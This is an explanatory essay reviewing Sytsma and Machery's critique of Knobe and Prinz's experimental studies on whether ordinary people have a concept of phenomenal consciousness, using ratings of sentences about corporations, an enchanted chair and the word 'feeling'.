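# Sytsma and Machery's Critique of Knobe and Prinz on Intuitions about Consciousness

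## What did Knobe and Prinz find, and what did they conclude?

Experimental philosophers use surveys and experiments to study what people ordinarily think about philosophical questions. They disagree about whether people without training in philosophy or the science of the mind have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of mental life, such as what it is like to be in pain or to see red. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz, two philosophers then at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, argued that ordinary people do have this concept, based mainly on how people talk about companies. A year later, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh argued that the evidence does not show this. They also ran three studies of their own and proposed simple robots as a better comparison.

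Knobe and Prinz's article, *Intuitions about Consciousness: Experimental Studies*, was available in draft by December 2006, when The Brains Blog's *Consciousness and X-Phi WIPS* (2006) pointed readers to it. In *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, Sytsma traces the beginnings of experimental philosophy of mind to the published version.

### Why the concept matters

Knobe and Prinz took the term "phenomenal consciousness" from the philosopher Ned Block, but people make judgments about it in everyday life. Knobe gives two examples in *Can a Robot, an Insect or God Be Aware?*, a 2008 article for Scientific American. People throw a broken computer in the trash because they feel certain that it cannot suffer, and few cooks worry that a lobster is dreading being cooked. Philosophers usually count pain and joy as phenomenal states, and beliefs and intentions as non-phenomenal.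 For example, someone can believe all afternoon that a shop closes at six without the belief feeling like anything.

A mental state also has a functional role, which consists of its typical causes and effects, including behaviour. For example, touching a hot pan causes pain, which makes the cook pull back, swear and run the hand under cold water. Philosophers of mind have long asked whether something whose states have all the right causes and effects must also feel anything.

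Group agents are organisations that people speak of as if the organisation itself believed, wanted or decided things. List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, gives corporations, courts, NGOs and states as examples. It sounds normal to say that Microsoft believes Google is a competitor, though it may be unclear whose belief that is.

Why should anyone care whether ordinary people have the concept? Mostly because of what philosophers have rested on the assumption that they do. David Chalmers's "hard problem" is the problem of explaining why the physical processing in a brain comes with any experience at all. The problem presupposes that there is such experience to explain, and Chalmers supports this by calling consciousness "the most central and manifest aspect of our mental lives". Sytsma and Machery drew the consequence. If consciousness is that manifest, ordinary people could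 hardly lack the concept; if they turn out to lack it, consciousness can hardly be as obvious as Chalmers claims. (They would still feel pain, of course. What they would be missing is the philosopher's way of grouping pain with joy and with seeing red, as states that share a felt side.)

Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*, collects statements similar to Chalmers's from other philosophers and scientists. According to one, nearly everybody believes that there is something it is like to be a hamster, but nothing it is like to be a rock or a planet. Sytsma and Fischer, in *‘Experience’, Ordinary and Philosophical*, find the same idea in common arguments for realism about phenomenal consciousness, the view that it really exists. Chalmers has sometimes been more cautious. According to *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, he assumes only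 tentatively that most people share the intuitions that make consciousness seem a special problem.

According to Sytsma, Knobe and Prinz wanted to study people's intuitions for their own sake, whatever those intuitions might imply for theories of consciousness.

### Ten sentences about a company

Researchers cannot ask people whether a company has phenomenal consciousness, because people will not know the phrase. The word "consciousness" is not much better. Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, notes that roughly 13,000 of its 21,011 occurrences in a large corpus of American English come from academic articles and scientific blogs, and that it often means no more than being awake. Researchers therefore usually ask about particular states that everybody has words for, and check whether people sort them the way philosophers do, since people's sorting can reveal a concept even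 when their language has no name for it.

Knobe and Prinz needed something to which people would grant some mental states and perhaps refuse others. In *Finding the Mind in the Body*, Knobe (2011) explains why they chose a corporation. It takes in information, plans and pursues goals, much as a person does, but it has no biological body, only departments and committees. Ordinary usage already gave a hint of what they would find. In the corpus data that Reuter describes, phrases like "Microsoft intends" were common, while phrases like "Microsoft feels happy" did not appear.

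In their second study, Knobe and Prinz asked participants to rate ten sentences about an invented company, Acme Corp., from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Five sentences ascribed non-phenomenal states to Acme: believing that its profit margin would soon rise, intending to release a new product in January, wanting to change its corporate image, knowing that it could never compete with a rival in pharmaceuticals, and having just decided on a new marketing plan. The other five ascribed phenomenal states: experiencing great joy, getting depressed, feeling excruciating pain, experiencing a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising, and vividly imagining a purple square.

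Means ranged from 5.2 to 6.6 for the non-phenomenal sentences and from 2.1 to 4.7 for the phenomenal ones. The difference between the two sets was statistically significant.

It is less clear which mean belongs to which sentence. A table in Sytsma and Machery's preprint gives the sentence about a sudden urge the second-lowest of the phenomenal means, but Knobe and Prinz wrote that they were surprised at how high that sentence had scored. Reuter's figures for the sentences about joy and the new product also differ from the table. All the figures fall within the ranges above, so the overall pattern is the same whichever pairing is correct.

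Knobe and Prinz were bothered by the original score for the "sudden urge" sentence, so they ran a quick follow-up. Participants who read that Acme was "experiencing" the urge gave a mean rating of 2.9, and those who read that Acme was "feeling" it gave 3.9, for an overall mean of 3.5. Knobe and Prinz concluded that chance might have inflated the original score. That seems a fair guess, though it is a little odd that the sentence sounded better to participants with "feeling", the key word in the fourth study, than with "experiencing".

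The study shows a clear gap between two sets of sentences, but the ratings are milder than Knobe's later claim that people regarded sentences about a company's feelings as "completely wrong, sometimes laughably so". A mean of 4.7 is on the natural side of the midpoint, and even 3.5 describes a sentence that sounds somewhat off. The gap may not be limited to Americans. Knobe and Prinz also cite unpublished data in which Michael Bruno, Bryce Huebner and Hagop Sarkissian found the same effect in Hong Kong, though the difference between what people ascribe to groups and to individuals was smaller there.

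### An enchanted chair, and the word "feeling"

In their third study, Knobe and Prinz considered two explanations for why people would deny that a company has feelings, both based on what the company consists of. People might compare it physically with a human being and find it too different. Or they might apply a much more specific restriction, for instance against attributing feelings to anything that consists of other agents, as a company consists of its staff.

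To separate the two, Knobe and Prinz described a chair that a powerful sorceress had given a mind. The chair thinks, plans and makes requests, and it complains when people carry them out wrongly. Knobe and Prinz asked whether the chair could feel happy or sad, and the mean answer on a seven-point scale was 5.6. The mean for the same question about Acme was 1.8.

A chair is physically nothing like a person, so Knobe and Prinz took the result to favour the more specific restriction. They acknowledged that nobody had yet asked what people would say about a corporation under the same sort of spell, although Adam Arico and Shaun Nichols were designing a study to find out. Until someone did, it was unclear whether people treated the chair differently from Acme because it was a single thing or because it was magical.

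The fourth study was again about language. People balk at "Acme Corp. is feeling upset", and Knobe and Prinz saw two possible explanations. The first is that people hear the phrase, think of the concept of being upset, and decide that no company can meet its conditions. The second is that the phrase applies only if the company is both upset and phenomenally conscious, and people think a company can be upset but not phenomenally conscious.

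The accounts make different predictions about sentences without the word "feeling". If a company cannot be upset at all, "Acme Corp. is upset" should sound as bad as it does with "feeling" included. If the problem is attributing a feeling, the sentence should sound fine. Knobe and Prinz favoured the explanation with two demands. To test it, they added sentences to the earlier list and used a "feeling" condition and a "no-feeling" condition.

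| State | Without "feeling" | Mean | With "feeling" | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | "regrets its recent decision" | 6.1 | "is feeling regret" | 2.8 |
| Upset | "is upset about the court's recent ruling" | 5.3 | "is feeling upset" | 1.9 |

These are large drops, more than three points each on a scale that has only six points between its ends. Knobe and Prinz concluded that people are perfectly willing to say that a company regrets something or is upset, and that the problem comes only when the company has to *feel* it. (The sentences also differ in length and content, which Sytsma and Machery would take up.)

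The fourth study used only four sentences, but it matters to the argument because it addresses an objection to the second study. The phenomenal sentences in the second study were mostly about emotions and sensations, so a sceptic could say that people just dislike attributing emotions to companies. In the fourth study, participants were willing to attribute regret, which is also an emotion, to Acme as long as the sentence didn't mention feeling.

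### From the ratings to a concept

Getting from these numbers to a claim about what concepts people have takes several steps, and only some of them are data.

Participants rated some sentences about Acme as natural and others as much less natural. It takes some interpretation to conclude that they attributed beliefs to Acme but not joy, because "Acme intends to release a new product" could be a loose way of talking about its managers. Knobe raises this possibility and answers it with a brain-imaging study that he ran with Anna Jenkins, David Dodell-Feder and Rebecca Saxe. People reading such sentences showed activity in the regions that researchers associate with thinking about other minds, particularly the right temporoparietal junction. This is some reason to think that the sentences are not just metaphors, though Knobe goes on only to "assume for the moment" that people really do ascribe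 mental states to corporations.

Knobe and Prinz next claim that the sentences people reject are the ones about states that require phenomenal consciousness. The gap in the ratings is data, but Knobe and Prinz sorted the sentences into phenomenal and non-phenomenal themselves, following what philosophers usually say. Philosophers do not agree on every case. For example, Knobe and Prinz classed "Wants to change its corporate image" as non-phenomenal, while Reuter lists desires among the states that philosophers have taken to be both phenomenal and directed at something. The claim that people reject these sentences *because* they see that the states require consciousness and think that companies have none is a further interpretation, supported mainly by the fourth study.

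Knobe and Prinz considered the rival explanation that people refuse to call Acme depressed because companies do not do what depressed people do. If so, the ratings would reflect functional roles, and people would not need a concept of consciousness to produce them. Knobe and Prinz replied that a company could easily have a state with the right role. In their example, a department at Microsoft monitors cash flow. When cash runs low, it warns all the other departments, which pause their projects and consider what mistakes they might have been making. Such a state would have roughly the causes and effects that people associate with feeling depressed. At the very least, they argued, it would resemble human depression in its role as closely as a company's "intentions" resemble human intentions, and people readily ascribe intentions to companies.

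The cash-flow department is a thought experiment about what a company could be like, and no participant read about it. The argument depends heavily on this thought experiment, because without it the rival explanation is not ruled out. Sytsma and Machery directed their main objection at this part of the argument.

If the thought experiment does work, a company can have a state with the functional role of depression and people will still refuse to say that it feels depressed, so something besides the role must be guiding them. Knobe and Prinz proposed that this is physical make-up, writing that people's ascriptions of consciousness are "sensitive not only to functional information but also ...". They concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, separate from their concepts of believing, intending or even regretting, and apply it partly on the basis of what a thing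 is made of.

If that is right, it conflicts with a familiar view of how people think about minds. As Knobe describes this view, people posit mental states to explain what something does, much as physicists posit unseen particles. Someone who reasoned only in this way would not need to know whether the thing was made of flesh or was a committee once they had explained its behaviour.

The 2008 studies are rather vague about how much physical make-up matters, and which part of it. The result for the enchanted chair favoured something specific, such as a rule against seeing consciousness in agents that consist of other agents. By 2011 Knobe was suggesting more broadly that companies lack "the right sorts of bodies", and that faces, flesh and a biological nature prompt people to see consciousness. But the chair has none of those, and participants mostly thought it could be happy or sad.

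## Is a company a fair comparison for a person?

Suppose someone lacks the concept of phenomenal consciousness, so it has never occurred to them that pain, joy and seeing red have anything in common. They can still tell when people are in pain, because they know that people in pain wince, cry out and hold the sore spot. If a researcher asks them to rate the sentence "Acme Corp. is feeling excruciating pain", they will find it absurd, because a company has no body to do these things with. Someone who has the concept but thinks that companies have no experiences will also find it absurd. Both will give the sentence the lowest rating, so the researcher can't tell from the ratings which of them has the concept.

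Sytsma and Machery had this problem in mind when they set two requirements for showing by experiment that ordinary people have the concept of phenomenal consciousness. First, people must ascribe phenomenal states to some agents and not to others. Second, these ascriptions must reflect more than differences in how the agents behave or function, which we can call the behaviour requirement.

Sytsma and Machery meant the behaviour requirement only as a rule about evidence, not as a claim about the concept itself. They allow that people might have the concept and use behaviour to decide where it applies, as a parent who sees a child limping concludes that the foot hurts. But someone who lacked the concept and knew only about wincing would give the same answers as the parent. To show that people have the concept, a researcher needs a case in which people treat two agents differently even though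 the agents' behaviour gives them no reason to.

### What a company cannot do

Sytsma and Machery argued that the Acme studies do not fairly compare a company with a person. "Acme Corp. is now experiencing great joy" may sound weird because people cannot easily picture a company in a state that functions like joy. A company cannot smile or laugh, "or even wag its tail". They thought a similar problem affected each of the other phenomenal sentences. If so, the comparison has a confound, because this difference between companies and people could explain the ratings just as well as a lack of consciousness could.

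Their first study tested whether people see this difference. They recruited 75 students at the University of Pittsburgh, with a mean age of 22, and excluded two who were graduate students in philosophy. Of the rest, 51 rated Knobe and Prinz's ten sentences, plus two more about being upset and regretting. The other 22 rated ten sentences about behaviour, five about things that companies do and five about things that normally only individuals do. The scale again ran from 1 to 7, with 4 marked "intermediate".

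| Sentences about Acme | Lowest mean | Highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Phenomenal states | 1.6 (feeling excruciating pain; imagining a purple square) | 4.0 (a sudden urge to pursue internet advertising) |
| Non-phenomenal states | 5.6 (knowing that it can never compete with a rival) | 6.5 (intending to release a product) |
| Individual behaviour | 1.2 (eating a burrito; being murdered in a mugging attempt) | 2.0 (having insomnia) |
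| Corporate behaviour | 6.2 (suing a rival; funding research on solar cars) | 6.7 (building a factory) |

Companies obviously do not eat burritos, and Sytsma and Machery admit that the result is not very surprising. They wanted to set the gap for behaviour beside the gap for mental states, and they describe the two as comparable. That is roughly right. Averaging the means in each set gives a gap of about 4.9 points for behaviour and 3.6 for mental states.

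The confound exists, but that does not show that it caused the refusals. Sytsma and Machery at first write only that people "might be reluctant" to ascribe phenomenal states to Acme because of what it cannot do. But they go on to say that Knobe and Prinz's second study provides "no evidence" that people have the concept, which is true only if behaviour explains the ratings about as well as consciousness does.

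For one sentence it does rather better. Knobe and Prinz had put the high score for the sudden urge to pursue internet advertising down to chance. In the Pittsburgh replication it scored 4.0, more than a point above any other phenomenal sentence, so chance now looks like a poor explanation. Behaviour offers a simple one. Someone with an urge to advertise online goes and buys advertising, and a company can do that. (The sentence also specifies what the urge is for, which may help it to sound natural.)

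The purple square is much harder for Sytsma and Machery to explain. A person vividly imagining a purple square need not do anything, so it is hard to see which missing behaviour makes the sentence weird when it is about a company. Yet it scored 1.6, the same as excruciating pain. Sytsma and Machery could appeal to functional role more broadly, since people who imagine purple squares have usually seen purple things and can describe or draw what they imagine. That may be enough, but this explanation is very different from one based on smiles and wagging tails, and it is similar to the idea that a company can't imagine things because it has no inner life.

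The list of behaviours is also a problem, because eating, napping, walking the dog and being murdered (which is not really a behaviour) all require a body. Knobe and Prinz held that physical make-up guides people's judgments about consciousness, but a company's make-up is also why it cannot nap. The study therefore cannot show whether people care about bodies themselves or about what bodies allow a thing to do.

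### Two kinds of state in one company

Adam Arico, a philosopher then at the University of Arizona, had a more basic doubt. In a note to *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects* (2010), he calls the appeal to behaviour "somewhat mysterious". All ten of Knobe and Prinz's sentences were about the same company, and participants accepted some but were reluctant to accept others. It is unclear how a difference between companies and people could explain a difference between two kinds of state in one company.

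Sytsma and Machery's paper provides the basis for an answer. Companies are capable of the behaviour that goes with some mental states but not others. An intention to release a product normally leads to releasing it, which Acme can do. Wanting a new corporate image might lead to hiring a new head of marketing, and participants gave the sentence about wanting a new image 6.6. People express joy by smiling and laughing, which a company cannot do. This limitation should therefore lower the ratings for joy but not for intentions, which is the pattern in the data.

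I think this answers the question as Arico put it. It also makes the behavioural explanation testable for each mental state. Sytsma and Machery did not run such a test, but researchers could ask some people which behaviours go with each state, ask others whether a company can do those things, and check whether the answers correlate with the ratings.

Arico's complaint about controls still holds, though. He argues that studies of how people ascribe phenomenal states to groups need two comparisons, one with non-phenomenal states and one with individuals. Knobe and Prinz's list allowed only the first, and the Pittsburgh replication used the same list. "Is now vividly imagining a purple square" might sound odd when said of an individual too. Arico ran the missing comparison himself, in an experiment that bears mainly on the word "feeling".

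He later questioned whether the sentences are about the company. Phelan, Arico and Nichols (2013), in *Thinking things and feeling things*, present evidence that people generally read such sentences distributively, as ascribing mental states to various members of the group. On that reading, someone who accepts "Acme believes that its profit margin will soon increase" is thinking of Acme's staff. Researchers could then learn little from the ratings about what sort of mind people think a company has, which would undermine both Knobe and Prinz's explanation and the behavioural one.

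### Microsoft's bad quarter

Knobe and Prinz anticipated the behavioural objection and answered it with an imaginary Microsoft whose cash-flow department puts the firm in a state like depression. Sytsma and Machery replied that the ratings depend on what participants took Acme to be like, not on what a company could be like. Participants had read nothing about cash-flow departments, and it seems unlikely that many of them made one up. If they did not, "Acme Corp. is getting depressed" may have sounded odd simply because they could not picture Acme doing what depressed people do.

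This seems to me clearly correct, and a result from the same paper gives it some support. In the third study, other participants read the cash-flow story with Acme in place of Microsoft, and they gave "Acme Corporation is depressed" a mean rating of 4.1. Without the story, participants had given "is getting depressed" a mean of 1.9. The comparison is loose because the wording and the participants were different, but it suggests that people had not been imagining such a story on their own.

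Sytsma and Machery put more weight on another reply. One can describe what depression does abstractly, as a slowdown after a setback that leaves time to think, or concretely, as lying awake at four in the morning and leaving dinner uneaten. Microsoft fits only the abstract description. If people have the concrete one in mind, they would not recognise the state that the cash-flow department produces in Microsoft as depression.

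Sytsma and Machery suspected that people have the concrete notion of depression in mind. They searched Google for "recognizing depression" and took symptoms from the first website, because they wanted the layperson's picture of depression, not the psychiatrist's. The symptoms included insomnia, changes in appetite and weight, restlessness and headaches. They pointed out that "Acme Corporation has insomnia" had scored 2.0, very close to the 1.9 for getting depressed.

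This is weak evidence. A website on recognising depression will list the signs that other people can see, whatever its readers think depression is. The match between 2.0 and 1.9 means little when "Acme Corporation is walking the dog" scored 1.7. The neutral 4.1 is more useful to Sytsma and Machery, because it shows that participants did not find it natural to call Acme depressed even with the abstract role spelled out. Sytsma and Machery suspected that participants took the story for a technical redefinition of the word.

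Sytsma and Machery quote Knobe and Prinz's fallback claim that the match is at least as close as it is for a company's "intentions", but they do not directly answer it. The answer to Arico would also work here. A company's intention to build a factory can lead to a factory, just as a person's can, but a company's depression involves no sleepless nights.

### The chair again

The enchanted chair looks like a counterexample to this, since participants attributed feelings to it even though, like a company, it cannot smile. Sytsma and Machery respond in a footnote, added after a referee raised the point. They say that the chair is an individual with a mind of its own and behaves as an individual. Because it is magical, they expect most people to assume that it can show the usual signs of happiness and sadness, but not to assume the same about Acme.

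Part of this comes from the story that participants read, in which the chair complains when people carry out its requests wrongly, as a displeased person would. The rest is a guess about what participants imagined, and Sytsma and Machery had criticized Knobe and Prinz for relying on that kind of guess. Still, the chair is compatible with Sytsma and Machery's explanation, which is all they need to show.

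### Could anyone meet the behaviour requirement?

By 2011 Knobe had accepted that corporations differ from human beings in many ways and that any of these differences might explain the results, though he still held that a corporation can behave as if it were upset. Like Sytsma and Machery, he turned to robots for a closer comparison to humans.

Researchers may be able to find a closer comparison, but not a perfect one. However carefully they describe two agents as behaving alike, participants can assume differences that the description doesn't mention. Sytsma and Machery concede that this objection applies to their own proposal, and hope only that the remaining differences are smaller between two individuals than between an individual and a company.

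Their point about concrete roles weakens their case further. If headaches belong to the functional role of depression, then nothing without a head can have that role, and the more bodily detail the role includes, the fewer things other than human beings can share it. With enough detail, every physical difference becomes a functional one, and no experiment could meet the requirement to match functional roles. To keep the requirement usable, researchers have to match only the behaviour that people rely on when they ascribe a state, and they would first have to find out what that behaviour is.

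People may also stop distinguishing between agents once the match is good enough. Mark Phelan, drawing on work with Wesley Buckwalter, argues for something like this in *The Analytic Functionalists Were (Probably) Right!*, a post on The Brains Blog. Analytic functionalism is the view that people's everyday concepts of mental states are concepts of functional roles. Phelan reports that people ascribe happiness and anger to a disembodied ghost as readily as to its living counterpart if the ghost's states have the right causes and effects. He adds that many studies that seemed to show otherwise did not control for function.

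That may not mean that people lack the concept of phenomenal consciousness. Eric Thomson, commenting on Phelan's post, asked whether it confuses the evidence for a mental state with what the state consists in. His example is a grandmother with a stomach ache. She surely thinks that her stomach hurts because of how it feels to her, not because the ache fills some abstract causal role, but she may still judge by groans and grimaces whether somebody else is in pain. Sytsma and Machery had already allowed for people like her. Their test can therefore provide evidence that people have the concept when they distinguish between well-matched agents, but a failure to distinguish is much weaker evidence that they lack it.

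Another way to control for behaviour is to keep the agent the same and vary only the state. Knobe and Prinz had tried this in their fourth study, with "upset" and "feeling upset", and Sytsma and Machery accepted that the behavioural confound could not explain the result. They reasoned that both states belonged to a single company, but that is equally true of the ten sentences in the second study. A better reason is that being upset and feeling upset presumably go with the same behaviour. Sytsma and Machery objected instead to the wording of the fourth study's sentences.

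## Does the word “feeling” mark conscious experience?

Participants in Knobe and Prinz's fourth study accepted that Acme was upset but not that it felt upset. The limits on what a company can do don't explain this difference. Knobe and Prinz attribute it to the word "feeling", which they think people take to mean that the company must also be conscious.

The sentences Knobe and Prinz compared, "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" and "Acme Corp. is feeling upset", differ in more than the word "feeling". Only the first has a context phrase, which tells the reader what Acme is upset about. The regret sentences had the same problem, since Knobe and Prinz compared "regrets its recent decision" with "is feeling regret". Testing the effect of "feeling" requires a minimal pair, two sentences that differ only in that word. Sytsma and Machery suspected that the missing phrase had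 lowered the ratings of the "feeling" sentences.

### Moving the context phrase

Sytsma and Machery tested this by moving the context phrase to the sentences with "feeling". Of the 51 Pittsburgh students who rated the ten sentences about Acme's mental states, some rated "Acme Corporation is feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" and "Acme Corporation is feeling regret about its recent decision". The rest rated "Acme Corporation is upset" and "Acme Corporation regrets".

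This time the sentences with "feeling" scored slightly higher. "Feeling regret" scored 3.9 and "regrets" 3.2, while "feeling upset" scored 3.9 and "upset" 3.0. Sytsma and Machery write that their results "actually reversed" the earlier ones, which is too strong, because neither difference was statistically significant at the usual threshold. If the wording made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as large as the one for regret about 15 per cent of the time (p = .15), and at least as large as the one for upset about 6 per cent of the time (p = .059).

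The new pairs also differ in more than the word "feeling". Knobe and Prinz added the context phrase only to the sentences without "feeling", while Sytsma and Machery added it only to the sentences with "feeling". Together, the two papers cover all four combinations of the word and the phrase. The means in bold are Knobe and Prinz's, and the others are Sytsma and Machery's.

| Wording | With context phrase | Without context phrase |
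|---|---|---|
| "regrets" | **6.1** | 3.2 |
| "feeling regret" | 3.9 | **2.8** |
| "upset" | **5.3** | 3.0 |
| "feeling upset" | 3.9 | **1.9** |

When the context phrase is included, adding "feeling" lowers the rating for regret from 6.1 to 3.9 and for upset from 5.3 to 3.9. The drops are smaller without the phrase. Taken together, the Pittsburgh data and the data they were meant to refute therefore suggest that "feeling" does matter, even though the Pittsburgh data look like a refutation on their own.

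However, each of those comparisons takes one number from each paper, and the two groups of participants used the scale differently. The five phenomenal sentences that both groups rated averaged 3.1 among Knobe and Prinz's participants and 2.4 among the Pittsburgh students, so the Pittsburgh students seem to have given lower ratings in general.

One way around this is to compare ratings only within each paper. Suppose that a context phrase adds C points to a rating and "feeling" subtracts F points. In Knobe and Prinz's regret pair, the sentence without "feeling" also had the context phrase and scored 3.3 points higher, so C + F = 3.3. In the Pittsburgh pair, the sentence with "feeling" had the context phrase and scored 0.7 points higher, so C − F = 0.7. Solving these gives C = 2.0 and F = 1.3. The same calculation for upset gives C = 2.15 and F = 1.25.

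This estimate is rough, because it assumes that the effects of the phrase and the word simply add up and are similar in both samples. "Acme Corporation regrets" is also incomplete, since it doesn't say what Acme regrets. If that lowered its ratings, the true value of C − F is below 0.7 and F is above 1.3, so a complete sentence would have given more support to Knobe and Prinz's view.

"Acme Corporation is upset" is a complete sentence without the word "feeling", yet it scored only 3.0. This is the Pittsburgh result that most weakens Knobe and Prinz's case, because they had predicted that people would be "perfectly willing to ascribe upsetness to a corporation". On these figures, the context phrase accounts for about three-fifths of the drop that they had attributed to "feeling". Sytsma and Machery were right about the flaw, but their second study does not show that "feeling" has no effect.

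### The stockbroker's speech

Sytsma and Machery's third study used a real minimal pair. In classroom settings, 48 students with a mean age of 21 read about John, a stockbroker giving a speech to investors. John describes depression abstractly, as a slowdown that gives time to reflect, and applies this description to Acme, using the cash-flow story that Knobe and Prinz had told about Microsoft. He then advises investors to wait before buying the stock, either because "Acme Corporation is depressed" or because "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed".

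If Knobe and Prinz were right, "depressed" should sound natural here and "feeling depressed" should sound weird. The mean ratings were 4.1 for "depressed" and 4.0 for "feeling depressed" (p = .85).

How much a result like this shows depends partly on the study's power, the probability of finding a significant result if there is a real difference of a given size. Sytsma and Machery calculated a power of .76 for a large effect (by convention, 0.8 standard deviations), and they reasonably argued that Knobe and Prinz's hypothesis predicts an effect that large. But for a medium effect (0.5 standard deviations), the power was only about .4.

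The reported tests imply groups of 25 and 23 students, and the standard deviation in each was 1.5. The standard error of the difference between the means is 1.5 × √(1/25 + 1/23), or about 0.43 points. To be significant at the .05 level, the difference must be at least about 2.01 standard errors, or 0.87 points. A medium effect would be slightly smaller, at 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 points. If the true difference were that size, the result would be significant only about four times in ten.

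The same figures give a 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect of "feeling" that runs from a drop of just under one point to a rise of about 0.8. Knobe and Prinz's drops of more than three points are far outside this range. The drop of 1.3 from the combined table is also outside it, but by less, and that figure was for other emotions. A drop of half a point would fit the data.

A bigger problem is that both mean ratings were almost exactly 4, which the scale marked as "intermediate". Knobe and Prinz's hypothesis was about a company that people readily describe as being in some emotional state but refuse to describe as feeling it. The students did not readily call Acme depressed, so the study never created the situation the hypothesis describes. And if, as Sytsma and Machery suspected, the students took John to be redefining "depressed", those who read "feeling depressed" may have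 applied his definition to the whole phrase. We could then learn little from their ratings about what "feeling" means outside his speech.

Sytsma and Machery's conclusion allows for some of this, since they say only that people "do not necessarily see the term 'feeling' as a phenomenal indicator".

### McDonald's and Donald

In *Folk Psychology, Consciousness, and Context Effects*, Adam Arico tested every combination of wording on the same people. He wrote sentences about twelve states, with and without "feeling" or "experiencing", and with and without a context phrase. Some participants rated sentences about groups, such as McDonald's, the F.B.I., a sorority and a battalion. Others rated the same sentences about people with names like Donald and Sasha, a comparison he thought the earlier studies lacked. His statistics imply a small sample of 61 participants, 29 for the groups and 32 for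 the individuals.

Including "feeling" or "experiencing" made no significant difference for sentences about groups (t(28) = 0.64, p = .53). Adding the context phrase made these sentences sound much better (t(28) = 4.92, p < .00005), with or without those words, but it made no significant difference for sentences about individuals (t(31) = −0.14, p = .89). For example, "McDonald's is upset" sounds odd without further detail, while "Donald is upset" sounds fine.

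The results for individuals also help address the worry that the effect arises because sentences like "Acme Corporation regrets" are incomplete. Some of Arico's sentences about individuals without context, such as "Sasha is now strongly considering", are incomplete too. If incompleteness explained the whole effect, it should have lowered the ratings for individuals as well.

Arico had 29 people rate groups, so he could easily have missed a small effect of "feeling". Some of his pairs also differ in more than that word. "The F.B.I. is feeling pressure" becomes "The F.B.I. is under pressure", which need not describe a mental state, and "vividly imagining a purple square" becomes "strongly considering a purple square", which is hard to understand whether the subject is a person or a group.

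It is also unclear what the comparison measures, because Arico followed other researchers in counting a sentence as phenomenal only if it used a word like "feeling". He therefore counted "The battalion is in excruciating pain" as non-phenomenal, though pain is philosophers' standard example of a phenomenal state. The philosopher Uriah Kriegel suggested to him that people might hear the sentences without "feeling" as ascribing conscious states too, in which case "feeling" would add nothing. Arico resisted the suggestion, but it is hard to dismiss for pain. It would preserve the idea that people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness, but undermine Knobe and Prinz's best evidence for it, which was that people accept that a group has an emotion and reject only the claim that it feels it.

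Arico suggests that a context phrase helps a company and not a person because people ascribe mental states to whatever they class as an agent, and some contexts prompt them to class a group as one. For example, saying that the Giants felt proud "after they won the Super Bowl" prompts people to see the team as an agent, because winning is something agents do. He acknowledges that his data would fit equally well with the explanation that people just use "feeling proud" more loosely in such a context.

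Sytsma and Machery's objection about behaviour suggests a third explanation, which is that a context phrase gives the reader some idea of what the company might do. A company that is upset about a court ruling can appeal against it, but it is hard to picture what a company would do if it were just upset.

### What people use "feel" for

In Knobe and Prinz's own follow-up, the "sudden urge" sentence scored a full point higher with "feeling" than with "experiencing", which fits badly with their account. Researchers have treated both words as phenomenal language, so if people object to such sentences because the sentences imply that a company is conscious, the two versions should sound about equally bad. A more ordinary explanation for the gap is that people usually talk about feeling an urge, and "experiencing" one sounds stilted whoever has it.

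Reuter considers "feeling" perhaps the most promising everyday term for phenomenal consciousness, but notes that it does not normally extend to senses other than touch, so people speak of feeling an itch but not of feeling red. In a corpus study of how people talk about pain, Reuter found that they mostly say they "feel" a mild pain but "have" an intense one. Similarly, people talk about how things look or smell when they are less sure how things are. This suggests that "feel" can weaken a claim, whereas Knobe and Prinz treat it as adding a further requirement.

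The word "feeling" does seem to make some difference when people talk about emotions. Reuter also describes a corpus study with Díaz in which people distinguished being angry, happy or sad from feeling angry, happy or sad. This gives Knobe and Prinz some support, but the distinction need not be about consciousness. It could be between a lasting emotion and an episode of it, since someone can be angry with a brother for years and feel angry only when he telephones.

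Wyrwa objects to researchers deciding for themselves which everyday phrases come closest to the philosophers' term. One of his examples describes someone whose favourite music makes them feel joy. A philosopher will think of the experience of hearing it, but other readers may think only of a faster heartbeat and a stamping foot.

### From Pittsburgh to Hong Kong

In a 2010 paper, Bryce Huebner, Michael Bruno and Hagop Sarkissian instead kept the mental state and the wording fixed and changed only whether an individual or a group was in that state. They also compared Americans with students taking courses in English at the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

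Soyo_Kim (2025), in *What Does the Nation of China Think About Phenomenal States?*, reproduces parts of the paper that explain why Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian did this. Ned Block had argued that if having a mind depended only on functional organisation, suitably organised citizens of China would together have mental states, which he thought offended common sense. But Yoshihisa Kashima and colleagues had found that East Asian participants were more willing than Western ones to ascribe agency to groups, and Huebner, Bruno and Sarkissian wondered whose common sense the idea offended.

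Huebner later reported in *Genuinely collective emotions* that the two populations differed significantly in how they ascribed mental states to groups, but that the researchers also replicated Knobe and Prinz's original effect. Reuter also describes the study as a replication. Wyrwa states that the difference between phenomenal and non-phenomenal ascriptions disappeared once researchers balanced their sentences. This is a fair description of Arico's experiment, but Huebner's and Reuter's accounts make it hard to accept for this study.

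The two findings are compatible, because people may be more reluctant to ascribe some states to groups even if the word "feeling" has little effect on their judgments. Changing the agent shows whether people treat groups and individuals differently, but not what effect the word has. Huebner doubts that such judgments reveal much about which things have minds, because he expects them to be highly malleable and to reflect ideology.

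### Who is upset when a company is upset?

All these experiments assume that a sentence about Acme refers to the company itself, but Phelan and colleagues think that people generally mean its members. According to Reuter, they asked participants to replace the group's name with a pronoun. Participants were more likely to choose a plural pronoun when the sentence ascribed a mental state, and it made no difference whether the state was phenomenal.

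Their reading would explain why context matters so much. If "Acme is upset" means that the people at Acme are upset, the reader needs some reason why they would all be upset, and a court ruling against their employer is a good one. The reader needs no such reason when the sentence is about one person, which fits Arico's finding that context made no difference in Donald's case.

In unpublished work that Huebner reports, Arico and colleagues asked people to sort sentences as literal or figurative, and people tended to sort "Some corporations want tax cuts" as literally true. But they could have taken the sentence to be literally true of the corporations' staff rather than of the corporations themselves.

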